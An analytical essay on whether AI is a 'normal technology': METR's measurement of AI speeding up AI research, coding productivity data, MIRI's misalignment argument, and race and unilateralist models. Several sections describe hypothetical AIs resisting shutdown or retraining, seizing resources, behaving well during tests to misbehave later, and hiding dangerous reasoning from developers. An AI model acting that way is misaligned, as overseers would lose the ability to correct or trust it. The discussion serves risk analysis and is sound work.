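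Luccioni and LaCroix object to special laws for a different reason. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (November 2026), they argue that "AI" doesn't name a single kind of technology, since people use it for methods, products, data centres and imaginary future machines. They conclude that policy meant to govern "AI" will necessarily fail, and they would repurpose existing regulation instead. Their complaint about vagueness is fair, but the conclusion is too strong. "Vehicle" covers both bicycles and lorries, so legislators specify which vehicles each traffic rule applies to. They can also base AI laws on a more precise criterion than the word "AI".

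### The replies

The fullest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project. Several of them wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. Alexander and his colleagues expect recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, to begin within 2 to 10 years of the reply.

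They argue that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, although the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it installs a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can simply open ChatGPT. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The scenario in *AI 2027* also requires adoption only by the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. An AI company can start using its newest model the day it works, so the usual delays hardly apply to the one use that could speed up everything else.

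Alexander's group also doubts that the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe are permanent. Self-driving cars needed decades of practice, but a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so the group attributes the delay to the software's inefficient learning. This is a good argument about learning but a weaker one about regulatory approval, because a regulator might still want years of evidence however quickly a car learned to drive.

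The two sides differ most over control. Alexander's group accepts audits and monitoring for systems of roughly human ability. With a much cleverer system, they think a lab would be like a spy agency, which needs loyal agents as well as secure computers. Their concern is misalignment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "speculative". They mean that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the matter, as further measurements did for an asteroid that briefly seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Alexander's group compares this view with early March 2020, when some people thought a global pandemic was too speculative to plan for. They are right that uncertainty about a risk is no reason to act as if it were zero, but their argument doesn't show that the risk of misalignment is large.

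Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens argues that events are already refuting both. She cites an extrapolation in which AI matches the best human forecasters by mid-2027, and an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, usually out-argued humans in one-to-one debates. Neither quite refutes the predictions, because the extrapolation only shows AI matching the best forecasters, and winning a debate is different from persuading someone to act against their own interests. But the forecasting prediction looks unlikely to hold for long.

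She grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market of 2035. But she objects that slow adoption is strong evidence about institutions and weak evidence about the technology they are adopting. Tractors, for example, took decades to replace horses but still displaced them from farm work.

Williams makes a related argument from the sceptics' side in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (November 2026). He doubts that superintelligence will arrive within a few years and transform everything, but he thinks the good sceptical arguments challenge only the predicted speed and scale of change, not its direction. He also notes that in a 2022 tournament, people with strong forecasting records gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July 2025.

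Ethan Zuckerman accepts most of the normal-technology argument but dislikes the word "normal". His Prospect article *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) describes a day in May 2025 when xAI's chatbot Grok answered unrelated questions with false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suspected that an engineer had botched the system prompt, the standing instructions a company sends to its model with every user's question. Zuckerman takes the episode as a sign of how abnormal AI is. If Tufekci was right, it is also a sign of how much the builder matters, because the same model with different instructions would have answered the questions users asked.

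### "Normal" as a political claim

Some critics object that calling AI "normal" makes it sound settled. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (November 2026), Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, argues that the word implies a view of progress in which technology moves in one direction and everyone else has to adjust. She thinks calling AI normal is a more polite way of asking people to surrender to the inevitable, much as prophets of doom and of abundance do. She draws on the historian David Noble, who studied automation in post-war American industry and argued that engineers anticipate what the powerful want so that they can go on working.

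Watters admits that her reading may be ungenerous, and on one point it is. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own future, and their theory depends on people being able to shape it. Her remark that AI still doesn't work as advertised is also hard to reconcile with a year in which a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

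Her question about power is harder to dismiss. Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage of resilience that it "does not impose costs on AI companies", but somebody still has to pay for it. If a developer sells a model that makes hacking easier and a school has to buy better security, the policy has moved the cost from the developer to the school. That may be the cheapest way to prevent the harm, but it is a political choice about who should pay, and calling the technology normal makes that choice easy to miss.

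### Is AI speeding up its own development?

In his keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, Narayanan said the theory was correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. This narrows the claim he and Kapoor made in September 2025, when they wrote that their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because the main limits on its power lie outside the system. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the published version of the talk, he still denies that any milestone in a lab could suddenly put everyone out of work, and adds that he isn't "particularly losing sleep" over self-improvement.

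The best evidence on this came four months later from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

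The estimate rests partly on an index that combines the models' scores on many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

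METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their tentative guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026 offers some support.

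A doubling of progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by how efficiently the lab uses that compute. Suppose both used to grow at the same rate, one unit a year each, and the growth of compute hasn't changed. Doubling the total from two units to four then requires efficiency to grow by three units, or three times as fast. Finding efficient methods takes labour, L, and compute for experiments, E. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally:

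rate of progress ∝ L^0.5 · E^0.5

With the same E and an exponent of 0.5 for labour, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, which she raises to about 10 because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging, but the exponent is an assumption. If it were 0.7, tripling the rate would take less than five times the labour.

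Forecasters had not expected this so soon. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that events were several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

Progress over the next three years depends on whether the doubling repeats. If progress stays at twice the old rate, those years will bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the rate starts at twice the old one and doubles each year, they will bring 14 years' worth. METR has measured one doubling, which is consistent with either path.

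This also makes Narayanan's condition look like the wrong test. He is waiting for a discontinuity, but Alexander's group predicted smooth curves that get very steep. A theory of slow change could therefore fail without anyone being able to say exactly when.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

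### Is everyone else speeding up too?

Evidence from outside the labs fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. Programmers took up AI quickly. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* reports that the share of new American code relying on AI rose from 5% in 2022 to 29% in early 2025. But according to Utrecht University, the same research found that productivity had risen by only 3.6% by the end of 2024, with all of the gain going to experienced programmers.

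In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers through several generations of AI tools up to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared their later output. Developers with all the tools, including agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved 180% more commits (bundles of related changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases, the finished versions that people can install.

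The economists' explanation is that each stage needs human effort as well as the output of the stage before. Someone has to review the code and decide whether it is fit to publish. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight, an assumption made here only to keep the numbers simple, the output Y of one stage is

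Y = [½ · A^(−3) + ½ · H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

where A is what AI supplies and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling A raises Y by 21%. Making A infinite raises it by only 26%. A team with unlimited free code would still be waiting for the reviewer.

Demirer and colleagues also found that new apps had become more common since mid-2025 across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. The finding is close to what the normal-technology view predicts, and it comes from the industry where AI is most advanced.

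In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, but few normal technologies have had sales grow this fast.

The coding study and METR's assessment are compatible. Demirer and colleagues warn that their data leave out software that companies write for internal use, which includes the code an AI company writes for its own research. That code is useful if it improves the next model, even if it is never marketed or widely downloaded. The human bottleneck may also loosen as models get better at checking work, so an elasticity estimated from the tools of early 2026 shouldn't be assumed to hold for later ones.

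AI therefore looks fairly normal in how fast it changes most workplaces, but much less normal in how fast it improves itself. This difference is a problem for a policy of resilience, which depends on slow institutions keeping up with fast ones.

### Exceptional, but not the same in every hand

Knowing whether AI is exceptional wouldn't settle whether its danger depends on who builds it. Nuclear power is exceptional by almost any standard, with its own treaties, inspectors and liability laws, yet its danger varies enormously between operators. The staff at Chernobyl in 1986 ran a badly designed reactor through a test with safety systems disabled, while other operators have run reactors for decades without a serious accident.

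Asbestos is the opposite case. It was a dull building material that nobody thought would transform civilisation, and it needed no new theory of government. But its fibres cause cancer however scrupulous the manufacturer is, because the danger is in the material itself.

AI could turn out to be an exceptional technology or a normal one. If self-improvement speeds up inside a few companies, AI will be more exceptional, and the builder may matter more because customers and regulators will have less time to correct a company's mistakes. Even if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, every developer's models could share a flaw caused by the training methods all developers use.

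## The case that the danger lies in the method, whoever uses it

The method view holds that developers' models do share a flaw of this kind, and that it becomes more dangerous as the models become more capable. The argument has four steps:

1. Very capable AI comes from a general method, the training of large neural networks, plus enough computing power.
2. Other organisations know the method or can rediscover it.
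3. The method doesn't let its users choose what the finished system will aim at.
4. So every organisation that builds a very capable system faces the danger.

In the conclusion, "faces the danger" could mean that every builder will fail, or only that every builder has the same problem to deal with. The first three steps of the argument support the second reading much better.

Critics tell Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu that their work will destroy the world. The three complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for them to answer (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They settled on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as the closest thing to one.

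### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to build a superintelligence, but he soon came to think that building one would be a disaster. Soares, now MIRI's president, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that if anyone builds superintelligence, the most likely outcome is that everyone on the planet dies.

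MIRI's *The Problem* sets out the case in stages, beginning with the claim that AI won't stop at human ability. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Computer hardware also leaves room to exceed human ability, since a transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire.

MIRI next claims that such a system would pursue goals. This means only that it would keep acting on the world in ways that lead to a particular outcome, whether or not it felt anything. The chess program Stockfish does this on a small scale. It keeps playing to win, and when an opponent blocks one plan, it switches to another. Long projects run into surprises, so finishing them takes the same persistence, and customers will pay for AI that can do it.

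Persistence becomes dangerous if the goal is wrong. A capable system has a reason to prevent people from switching it off or retraining it, because either would stop it from pursuing its current goal. It also has a reason to gather money, computers and influence, which help with almost any goal. MIRI therefore expects very different systems to resist shutdown and gather resources, even though nobody gave them a survival instinct. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect" if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends.

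Yudkowsky and Soares expect the goal to be wrong because developers grow AI models instead of designing them. *Resources for Chapter 2*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that AIs are code running on computers but contrasts them with handcrafted software. MIRI compares training to evolution, which selected human ancestors for passing on their genes. Humans ended up with a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Training might likewise give a model a stand-in for what its developer wanted, and the two might match until the model had options it never had in training.

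MIRI distinguishes choosing the right goal for an AI (outer alignment) from getting any chosen goal into it (inner alignment), and regards inner alignment as the more basic problem. On this view the danger lies in the method, because even a developer with excellent values and a perfect description of them would have no reliable way to instill them in a model.

The developer also could not safely find out by trial and error. Adler, in a review also called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the problem to a Mars landing, where engineers can only approximate the real conditions until the craft enters the atmosphere. Testing a superintelligence would be harder, because it could behave well during tests to get a chance to misbehave later. MIRI compares such tests to watching a candidate for office play a board game to find out whether he would abuse real power.

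MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't intervene aggressively soon. They say it makes no difference whether a company or an army builds superintelligence, or whether the country is a democracy or a dictatorship. On this view, nobody can win by building it before the wrong people do, since the builder wouldn't control it.

### The strong form and the weak form

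The strong form of the method view is that no builder can make superintelligence safely with present methods. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, another page on the book's site, that superintelligence from "any team using anything like modern methods" would cause a catastrophe. They don't think safe superintelligence is impossible in principle. MIRI expects that ways to build it exist, but thinks finding them could take several generations of researchers.

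The weak form of the method view is that every builder starts with the same danger but can reduce it by taking care. According to Collier's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book from September 2025, this is closer to what most AI safety researchers believe. They expect future systems to resemble present ones enough for today's safety work to be useful.

The weak form is compatible with most of the builder view, because if care reduces the danger, some builders will be safer than others. Only the strong form makes the builder's character irrelevant to whether a superintelligence turns out safe.

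Even if success were possible, Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI company would almost certainly fail, because companies don't take the problem seriously enough today. They don't expect competition to eliminate careless firms. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing's managers played down flaws in the 737 MAX's flight-control software before two crashes killed 346 people, yet both are still huge companies. Yudkowsky and Soares also criticise Anthropic for changing its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it couldn't meet them.

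These are fair points about competition, but they belong to the builder view. If a more serious company could succeed, it matters who builds the system. MIRI also mixes the two arguments when it lists the labs' conduct among its reasons for expecting bad goals. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence, and ten months later it disbanded the team after a wave of resignations. If no team could have succeeded, disbanding this one would make no difference to the outcome. The episode is better evidence for the separate claim that no existing company is careful enough.

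### Will somebody build it?

The scaling laws support the first step of the argument well, though how much of a model's ability comes from compute and how much from the particular firm is partly an empirical question. The second step is that the method won't stay with one firm. The basic recipe is already public, but newer techniques are often secret, so this step depends on how long firms can keep them secret.

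The history of nuclear physics suggests that keeping a dangerous method secret often fails. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes two cases. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium releases more neutrons than it uses, so a chain reaction might be possible. He told nobody at first, but he correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. Four decades later, when perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced together the mechanism and published it. However, nobody at the magazine could have built a bomb. Training a frontier model also takes scarce chips, so the argument that others will be able to use the method applies to rich organisations and much less to everyone else.

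Bostrom (2009) gives a more general version in *The Future of Humanity*. His technological completion conjecture is that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". On his view, funding one field instead of another changes the order of discoveries but not which ones are eventually made, because better instruments and general knowledge eventually make even a neglected capability obtainable with a tiny effort.

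Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could be wrong. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort, or people might never develop the technology it needs, even while research continues elsewhere. He adds that if the conjecture is right, having a capability still doesn't mean using it, and the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and the institutions in place when they do.

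Bostrom's conjecture has no deadline, so it is consistent with a thirty-year delay in building superintelligence. It therefore doesn't support the argument, sometimes based on it, that restraint is pointless because someone will build superintelligence anyway. The conjecture also concerns capabilities, and several technologies may lead to the same capability. Superhuman AI could be inevitable in Bostrom's sense and still arrive by a method that lets developers choose its aims. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on present methods producing it first.

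### Would the aims be bad enough?

Even if training leaves a model's aims partly to chance, those aims may not be disastrous. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini survey arguments for catastrophic risk in *Artificial Intelligence* and present dangerous power-seeking as following only under certain assumptions. Grace (2022) looked for gaps in such assumptions in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*.

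Grace first questions whether useful systems need to pursue goals relentlessly. A system could reliably tidy a house through a huge number of learned reactions, without looking for strange new ways to do it. Buyers might prefer this, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. In 2022 Grace also thought most demand might be for tools that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture. This now looks unlikely, because developers sell agents that work through long tasks alone. But an agent that works hard until a task is finished is still less relentless than one that would take over the world to finish it.

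Seizing power also doesn't help with every goal. Someone trying to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources. Seizing power helps mainly a system with long-term goals, and Grace sees limited commercial reason to train such goals into a system on purpose, though they might arise by accident.

Grace's most interesting objection is that an AI's aims might not be very wrong. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile. If a designer left out boredom, for example, the AI's ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that a face is fragile in the same sense, since it looks terrible without a nose. A child drawing from memory might leave the nose out, but neural networks trained on photographs include it, and a network trained on human behaviour might learn values about as well.

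This is a good reply to the worry that nobody can write down human values, but a weaker one to the worry about inner alignment, because a model can know exactly what people value without sharing those values. Anyone can see whether a generated face has a nose, but a model's answers don't reveal its aims as directly. Grace accepts that the comparison would fail for a system that understood its situation and only pretended to have the aims its developer wanted.

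Finally, Grace doubts that intelligence alone brings much power. Even with the help of a genius like John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years. This argument is convincing for one AI system slightly cleverer than a person, but not for the superintelligence MIRI has in mind. MIRI's minimum estimate is the equivalent of a small nation of brilliant scientists thinking 10,000 times as fast as people do. They would get through almost two centuries of thought in a week, though experiments would slow them down.

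Collier objects to the structure of the book's argument. Yudkowsky had already reached the book's conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to craft an AI by hand. He argued then that the values of an AI improving itself very fast would suddenly change. If this argument works, Collier says, it doesn't matter whether developers grow or craft the AI that starts the process. The danger would then come from superintelligence itself, and a better training method would help less than the book's emphasis on growing suggests.

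Collier also thinks that growing AI from human writing may make it less alien. Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, wrote furious messages after failing to break up a journalist's marriage, but jealousy is a very human failing, and developers have since made such outbursts rare. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the fixes won't carry over to much more capable systems. Collier agrees this is possible, but objects that their book uses the failures of current models as evidence and leaves out the fixes.

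Collier mainly disputes the claim that humanity gets only one try. She thinks this claim requires a sudden jump from ordinary AI to superintelligence, because gradual progress would let developers learn from smaller failures. Yudkowsky has denied that his arguments depend on a jump. He is partly right, because even with gradual progress there will be a first system that could take over, and nobody will have tested that situation before. But a developer who had controlled a nearly as capable system would know a lot more than one who had not. This is less reassuring now than when Collier wrote, because the recent speed-up at Anthropic leaves less time to study each system before the next one arrives.

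### From shared mathematics to shared risk

Even if the first three steps are right, two companies that use the same training method and can't choose their models' aims could still pose different risks. For a catastrophe, the model must have bad aims, the developer must fail to notice or carry on regardless, and the model must be able to do serious damage with the access it has. The shared method most directly affects the first of these conditions.

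Suppose, using invented numbers, that each company's model has a 20% chance of having dangerous aims. The careful company's tests catch three quarters of such models, and its security stops half of the rest, so its risk is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.50, or 2.5%. The careless company's tests catch only a quarter, and it has no effective security, so its risk is 0.20 × 0.75, or 15%. That is six times the careful company's risk, even though the mathematics of training is the same for both.

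The strong form has to deny that this can happen with a superintelligence. MIRI gives several reasons. A model that understands its tests can pass them. If developers reject models whose reasoning looks dangerous, training may teach the models to hide that reasoning without changing their aims. And a developer can't isolate the system completely without making it useless to customers, who want AI that acts on the world. If MIRI is right, tests and security would both fail in the example, and each company's risk would be 20%. For death to be nearly certain, the chance of dangerous aims would also have to be close to 100%.

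Those reasons become more plausible the further a system is above human ability. They're much less plausible for the systems that come just before, which may be able to do great harm but still make mistakes that people can catch. The strong form is therefore best understood as a claim about AI far more capable than people. Care does make a difference with present models, since a company can refuse to give an agent a password.

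MIRI also concedes that a cautious project might recognise the danger and halt, so the builder matters for that project. But MIRI argues that halting doesn't stop a less cautious project, so the world may be no safer. That argument depends on how the builders affect one another, which can't be worked out from the mathematics of neural networks.

### Racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to build AI among n teams, each with a capability c drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

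A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At e = 0 the team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Consider teams that don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ, and taking the win from a rival is worth s·e. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

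s·e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e·n)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(e·n), or zero if µ is at least e·n. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams produce a 50% risk and five teams produce 80%. A larger µ makes the race safer, because skill then counts for more than corner-cutting.

More information raises the risk. If all teams can see each other's capabilities, the risk at the same settings is 67% for two teams and 83% for five, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. More teams mean more danger, with one exception. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the formulas give a risk of 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

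The teams in this model are all alike, and none of them wants a disaster. Incentives put them in danger, which gives some support to the claim that replacing one company's managers with nicer ones won't help. But the model doesn't support the strong form of the argument, because it assumes that a team can achieve complete safety by going slower.

The model can also show how much one unusual builder might matter. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity. Suppose instead that there are two teams and µ is 1, but one team doesn't mind who succeeds, so its e is 0, while the other's is still 1. The indifferent team does best by taking full precautions. The hostile team's chance of winning is then 1 − s²/2, so its best s is about 0.82, which maximises s(1 − s²/2). It wins two races in three, and the total risk is about 12%, down from 50% when both teams are hostile. Most of the improvement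 comes from the hostile team, which can take more precautions because its rival is taking full ones.

Real companies may not respond so neatly, and they can't measure each other's safety level directly. Still, in this model one company's caution makes the world much safer even though the company loses the lead more often, which goes against the idea that caution only hands the lead to someone worse.

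### When one optimist is enough

Builders can also cause trouble without racing. Bostrom and colleagues consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom could take a step that affects the rest. Each person judges, with some error, whether the step is worth taking. If it is harmful, one person who wrongly thinks it worthwhile is enough for it to happen. They call this the unilateralist's curse. For example, many people could have brought rabbits to Australia and hadn't, but in 1859 Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two, expecting them to do little harm.

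If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging the step to be good, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the true value of the step is −1, and the errors in people's estimates of it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 16% chance of getting it wrong. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

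The model assumes that the value of the step doesn't depend on who takes it. For AI, this is the strong form of the method view, that building superintelligence is equally disastrous whoever does it. If that is true, the most optimistic capable organisation decides whether it gets built, and the good sense of the others doesn't help. But if some builders are much safer than others, the most optimistic one might be right that it is among the safer ones.

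Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should hold back more than their own judgement suggests. They could share their evidence first, accept a majority vote, or act only when their estimate is well above zero. In one version of the model, where the true value is as likely to be good as bad, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four people. In 1974, American biologists similarly agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed the dangers together.

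A vote among AI developers would leave out many of the people who doubt that AGI should be built, because people who think a project is a bad idea tend not to acquire the means to carry it out. Bostrom and colleagues foresaw this problem. Someone who decided in 2015 that AGI was too dangerous to build, for example, is unlikely to be running an AI company now.

The curse may be weaker than the formula suggests. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it doesn't affect all agents, since people who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. AI developers also read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If they all make the same mistake, adding another developer makes little difference.

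Bostrom and colleagues raise another objection themselves, which is that many people in history who ignored their peers did good, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They answer that people may remember the successes better, and that the curse may once have usefully offset excessive respect for authority. Neither point is very reassuring when a mistake could be irreversible.

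### Five developers

Once several developers have all decided to go ahead, the effect of their number on the overall risk depends on whether their individual risks are independent. Suppose five developers each run a 5% risk of disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. But if all five would fail for the same reason, either they all fail or none does, so the chance is still 5%.

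The Boeing 737 MAX crashes illustrate the difference between a careless operator and a flawed design. An airline with poor maintenance endangers its own passengers, and each additional careless airline adds a separate risk. The 737 MAX's software was flawed whichever airline bought the aircraft.

Real risks would probably come from a mixture of shared and separate causes. In the middle column below, each developer still has a 5% risk, but about half of it comes from a cause that would affect everyone.

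| Developers | All causes separate | About half shared | All causes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 5% |

An extra developer therefore adds more risk when developers fail for separate reasons than when they share a flaw. Going from four developers to five adds about four percentage points of risk if the causes are separate and none if they are shared. Anyone who wants to replace five competing projects with one careful one has to believe that many failures would have separate causes, or that competition raises everyone's risk, as it does in the race model.

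A method can give every developer the same odds of failure without making them all fail together. If training picks a model's aims partly at random, as MIRI's talk of losing lottery tickets suggests, each additional developer adds another chance of failure. If the method reliably produces the same bad aims, the outcome is in effect the same for everyone, however many developers there are. Testing different companies' models in the same situations can help distinguish these cases, at least for present models.

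One advantage of shared failures is that the first can warn every developer, provided that it is survivable. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide, including those of airlines that had never had an accident with it. A serious but limited AI accident could be a similar warning if other developers recognised that their own models had the flaw. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect such a warning from a superintelligence. They also put the shared risk far above 5%, so cutting the number of builders from five to one would hardly help. They want a worldwide halt that applies to the careful companies too.

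## The case that it matters who builds AI

People who oppose halting the careful companies usually argue that someone less careful would build AI instead. That argument works only if care makes a difference, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, has argued that it does. He thinks that even without a scientific breakthrough, a developer can improve the odds that an early, roughly human-level system is aligned well enough. For example, it can check answers more thoroughly before rewarding them, or attack its own models to find bad behaviour. These measures take time and money, and some companies will spend more on them than others, so it could matter which company builds such a system first.

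Karnofsky compares the situation to a race through a minefield, in which every runner wants to be ahead but one runner's mistake could kill them all. He has a personal stake in the question because his wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president. His argument is still good if effort reduces the danger, but under the strong form of the method view, effort does not reduce it.

### The arithmetic of a careful company

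Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company would have a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it built very capable AI first, and any of its rivals would have a 30% chance. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 30%. If it joins in and has a 25% chance of being first, the risk is

0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 30% = 26.25%

Joining lowers the total risk from 30% to 26.25%, and that reduction of 3.75 percentage points is a huge benefit if the catastrophe would kill everyone. But another strong competitor may also make every company hurry. If its entry raises every company's risk by about 14% (30/26.25 ≈ 1.14), the total returns to 30% and the benefit is gone.

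The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough idea of whether 14% is a lot. When µ and e are both 1 and no team knows anyone's capability, a fourth team raises the risk from 67% to 75%, a relative increase of 12.5%, so the careful company would do slightly more good than harm by entering. A third team raises the risk from 50% to 67%, a relative increase of a third, so the careful company would do more harm than good.

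The answer also depends heavily on how much safer the company really is.

| Careful company's own risk | Its chance of being first | Overall risk | Rise in everyone's risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 23.75% | 26% |
| 15% | 25% | 26.25% | 14% |
| 15% | 50% | 22.5% | 33% |
| 25% | 25% | 28.75% | 4% |

A company that is only slightly safer than its rivals can speed up the race only very slightly before the added danger cancels the benefit of its being safer. The third row shows why a company that believes this argument will want to lead. But it can raise its chance of being first only by building faster, which makes its rivals hurry.

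The calculations also assume that only the first builder matters. Suppose two rivals will each build the system eventually, each with an independent 30% risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 51%, and a careful third builder raises it to 58%. The careful builder then helps only if its success changes what the others do, for example by giving them a safety method to copy or by persuading governments to stop them.

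### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on that kind of influence. In October 2026 he replied to the AI policy campaigner Nathan Calvin, who had listed ways in which Anthropic behaved like any other company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build the technology responsibly. He adds that the strategy is far more effective if the company is at the frontier.

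If the rivals in the example copied enough of the careful company's methods to cut their risk from 30% to 27%, the overall risk would fall from 26.25% to 24%. Such copying has some precedent. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for stronger models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within nine months.

Amodei also listed things Anthropic had done to its own disadvantage. It supported a California law on frontier AI, filtered biology requests very aggressively, delayed its Mythos model and refused to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a company comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the comment better, though the comment follows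 fairly directly from his own strategy.

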